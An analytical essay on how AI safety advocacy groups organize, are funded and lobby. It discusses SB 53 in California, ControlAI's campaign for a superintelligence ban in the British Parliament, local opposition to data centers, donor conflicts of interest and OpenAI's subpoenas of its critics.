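A patron also needs someone to fund. In 1969 the political scientist Robert Salisbury compared the founder of an interest group to an entrepreneur starting a business. The founder offers members a set of benefits in exchange for dues, and may herself gain a salary, a reputation or progress for a cause. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-assessment algorithms. Encode later extended its advocacy to frontier AI.

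Salisbury's benefits include material rewards, the company of other members, and the chance to express one's values. Someone who marches to say publicly that AI companies are endangering her children gets that last benefit whatever the government does, so she has no reason to free ride. Sabatier, in *Interest Group Membership and Organization*, notes that Salisbury still followed Olson in treating material self-interest as the main motive, and that most later scholars gave political beliefs more weight. Conviction probably explains a march better than it explains the years of drafting and negotiation behind a law, which groups mostly hire staff to do.

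In *Strength in Numbers*, Trumbull (2012) disputes that organizing is the main problem for diffuse interests. He argues that they often win, and that their main difficulty is convincing legislators that their aims are more legitimate than industry's. They do this through alliances of activists, companies and regulators that share an account of how a policy serves the public. As Resilience relays the argument, diffuse groups have an advantage in establishing legitimacy, because people trust a group more when it has no obvious financial interest.

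Trumbull's cases come from consumer, credit, drug and farm policy, where people could see the product that affected them. They still help to explain the alliance behind SB 53, which combined safety groups, a sympathetic legislator and a developer, Anthropic. But Anthropic's support also made the alliance look more self-interested, which left it open to David Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture.

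Citizen groups made up about a quarter of the advocates on 98 lobbying issues in Washington and were often major players, according to a Cato Institute review of Baumgartner's study.

### The AI safety organizations

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the best-known funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. By the time it changed its name, it had directed more than $4 billion in grants, mostly to other causes such as global health. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) both makes grants and campaigns. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency that the institute valued at about $665 million in its tax filing.

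The groups that lobby are much smaller. Encode had three full-time employees in October 2025, according to Fortune. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit that organized a 2023 statement on extinction risk, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose criticisms of the FRONTIER Act were among the most detailed, works mainly on federal policy. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had between 9 and 15 employees in 2025 and early 2026. Current budgets are hard to find because American nonprofits can file their accounts as late as November of the following year, so most of their 2026 accounts will not be public until well into 2027.

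Other groups work on public opinion and information. PauseAI organizes protests calling for a halt to the development of more powerful models. Demand Progress, a progressive group with a much broader agenda, built a website that tracks Leading the Future's spending. The site covered 21 races at launch, according to Common Dreams. Such a site reduces the rational ignorance that Downs described, since one group gathers information that no single voter has reason to gather.

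### Sponsoring a bill in California

In California, an outside organization can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it, finding witnesses and collecting letters of support. Three groups sponsored SB 1047 in 2024: Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and Economic Security California Action, which is concerned with corporate power. After Governor Newsom vetoed it, Encode and Economic Security sponsored its replacement, SB 53, with a newer group called the Secure AI Project. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who had worked on the first bill for the Action Fund, worked on the second for Encode.

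Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, just over three months after the veto. The groups had salaried staff who could start on the next bill, whereas volunteers might have given up after such a defeat. The groups also accepted a bill that required much less of developers. It included a plan for a public computing cluster, which gave university researchers a reason to support it.

The groups' pressure alone cannot explain why Newsom signed SB 53, because he had vetoed the stricter bill that the same groups wanted. Wiener was eager to try again, the governor's academic advisers had recommended transparency, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The groups most plausibly helped by having a workable bill available when the governor was ready to sign one.

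### ControlAI and the British Parliament

ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In December 2024 it began contacting British parliamentarians, none of whom it knew. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that it had persuaded 125 of them to sign its statement by May 5, 2026. The assessment's two authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

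About three employees did most of this work, in more than 160 meetings. Roughly half of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated 5 to 10 signatures. One signature therefore took about two meetings or at least 1,000 emails. The gap is large enough that meetings with paid staff were almost certainly more effective than subscribers' emails, even though politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic to begin with.

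The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest, but that ranking depends on which legislators are counted. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and about half of the other 93 were in the unelected House of Lords. ControlAI therefore recruited about 46 members of the House of Commons in 16 months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, recruited 192 in five and a half years, which is the same rate. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, recruited 87 in one year. ControlAI's record is therefore not exceptional, though it is still impressive because those campaigns had the advantage of a familiar issue.

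Politicians also committed to little by signing. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised. A Labour member could sign it without opposing her own party. ControlAI later moved toward a ban, as its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) explains, but signing the original statement didn't necessarily mean supporting one.

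On September 8, 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. The bill would ban AI systems that can seriously damage British security because they can evade or disable human authorities, and would restrict work that leads to them. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that offenders could face large fines or prison. Because the bill defines a system by what it can do, a developer might not know whether a model was illegal until they had trained it. The restrictions on earlier work are meant to address this, but would require difficult judgments about which research leads to superintelligence.

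More than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government answered that it was not the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support. The government also rejected a proposal for an emergency "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* describes one version, proposed by the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones, as a last resort for stopping a runaway system.

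ControlAI's campaign has contributed to two debates in the House of Lords, the Sobel bill and an amendment that 11 MPs co-sponsored. It has influenced the agenda but has not yet changed the law. One reason may be that it mostly reached politicians who are not ministers, and ministers control most of the time the Commons has for legislation. Between October 2024 and December 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI, though ministers have many legitimate reasons to meet companies.

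### Why neighbors organize against data centers

People who live near a proposed data center can organize much more easily. Suppose the data center would cost a homeowner $10,000 through higher electricity bills and a lower house price. If an evening spent collecting signatures raises the chance of stopping it by one percentage point, the evening is worth $100 to her. The American in the earlier example also had $10,000 at stake in a safety rule, but his $100 gift returned only a tenth of a cent because his influence was 100,000 times smaller. The homeowner may also know the neighbors who don't help, so the social pressure Olson described can work on them.

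A company usually needs permission to build a data center, so delay helps neighbors who oppose it, whereas delay on a safety bill helps AI developers. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, found that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted another $98 billion over the next three months, according to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). In those three months, opponents blocked eight projects and delayed nine. Companies were also proposing many more data centers by then, so the increase doesn't show that individual projects had become easier to stop.

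NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centers in November 2026. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) found that voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local measures, while a consultancy cited in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counted 44 successful measures. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents.

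Most of these votes did not ban data centers. Despite its title, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) mentions at least six localities that voted for a ban. Many other measures limited electricity use, often to 25 megawatts, or paused approvals, for example for 180 days. According to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. The same article reports a campaign group's claim that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The claim comes from the companies' opponents, but if it is roughly right, the spending did little to help the companies.

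AI safety campaigners sometimes contrast their movement with the movement against data centers. They say that about 300 people attended PauseAI's London march in February 2026, while a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures and ended the project. The march figure matches the organizers' estimates of more than 300 (PauseAI, 2026) and around 300 (*One year of PauseAI UK*). The signature count and the claim that the petition ended the project are harder to confirm because people usually repeat the figure without naming the town.

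The comparison is also unfair because signing a petition takes a minute and marching takes most of a Saturday. More than 100,000 people signed an FLI statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, so the safety campaign is much larger when measured by signatures. But 1,800 people may be a large share of a small town's voters, and the officials who receive their petition can often stop the project themselves, while no official has comparable power over superintelligence.

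### Do allies strengthen safety rules?

An obvious strategy for safety groups is to ally with the neighbors, unions and parents. There is some evidence that these groups' concerns motivate people more than the risk of extinction does. In a 2026 experiment by Social Change Lab, a nonprofit, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100 and human extinction scored 14. An alliance could bring safety groups supporters they could not recruit alone.

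Alliances have been most effective at stopping proposals. The groups and officials who defeated the 2025 moratorium had to agree only that Congress should not block state AI laws, not on what those laws should say.

An alliance is harder to hold together when it wants a new rule, because politicians can satisfy one member without the others. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047 in 2024, but it cared most about stopping studios from copying performers with AI. Newsom signed two bills on that subject on September 17 and vetoed SB 1047 twelve days later. Similarly, a parents' group could have accepted the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which spared state protections for children, even though safety groups would have lost the state laws they had helped pass.

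Neighbors of data centers may be the least useful allies for a safety law. They have no reason to want tests or audits, and a company that cannot build in one Ohio town may build in another, with models that are just as dangerous. National Law Review points out that limits on new data centers also protect existing ones from competition and may let their owners charge higher rents. Some established operators would then be bootleggers in Yandle's sense. Nationwide restrictions could slow AI development by making computing power scarce, but they would slow medical research as well as dangerous models.

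The London march brought some of these differences together. PauseAI organized it with Pull the Plug and other groups, and its global head told the crowd that people worried about safety, labor, art and democracy had all concluded that AI should slow down, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* One participant wrote in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) that he feared superintelligence would kill everyone but was otherwise enthusiastic about AI, and that he thought the complaints about water use were "dumb".

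Talking about extinction doesn't seem to hurt allies who work on AI's immediate harms. In experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured only concern, however. Advocacy groups also have limited staff time, and a lobbyist who spends a week on electricity prices can't spend it on safety audits.

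An alliance is most promising when a single provision serves several of its members. Unions have their own reasons to want legal protection for employees who report dangers, and parents could learn from a public record of serious AI incidents. If safety groups put such provisions at the center of a bill, politicians will find it harder to satisfy the groups' allies separately.

### Donors and the public's consent

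The safety groups' dependence on a few donors is a weakness. If one large foundation changed its priorities, several groups might have to dismiss staff at once, as happened to Students for a Democratic Society. Donors also decide which ideas get heard. A group that wants liability for developers may find a donor while an equally sensible group that wants public ownership does not. More donors would help with both problems. But relying on donors is normal for citizen groups, and Leading the Future also depends on very few people.

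Some of the donors have invested in the companies they want regulated. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and reportedly moved his stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, so safety groups may come to depend even more on the company's share price. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

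Given these ties, one would expect the groups to support rules that Anthropic could accept and to be reluctant to support a ban, which would destroy much of the value of Anthropic's shares. FLI's statement against superintelligence is evidence that such holdings do not always decide a group's position. But a donor's influence would be hardest to notice when it consists of not funding a campaign. Groups could reduce suspicion by disclosing their donors and those donors' holdings in AI companies, as many scientific journals require authors to do.

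A more basic objection is that nobody chose these groups to speak for the public. Union members can vote out their leaders, but the people a safety law would protect cannot vote out a nonprofit's staff, and many have never heard of the group. Some would oppose its proposals if they knew the cost. Polls showing widespread worry about AI do not establish support for any particular bill, let alone a ban.

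Companies also lobby without a public mandate, and the legislators they persuade have to face voters. An advocacy group can legitimately argue that a rule would save lives even if most people have not thought about the rule, but it should not claim that the public has already agreed.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Small groups are also easier to intimidate than companies. In August 2025, while Encode was working on SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home during dinner. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who wanted to stop it from changing its corporate structure. Calvin said the company demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News, including FLI and the Midas Project, a small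 watchdog group.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. The suspicion had some basis, since Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case and Musk had given FLI $10 million in 2015. But Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, and the lawsuit alone does not easily explain why the company wanted documents about SB 53. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

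The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which Newsom signed the next month. They could still discourage future critics, even if OpenAI never meant them to. If a lawyer needs 100 hours at $500 an hour to answer a subpoena, the bill is $50,000. That is trivial for OpenAI but could be a large part of a three-person group's budget. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said insurers refused to cover his organization because of the subpoena.
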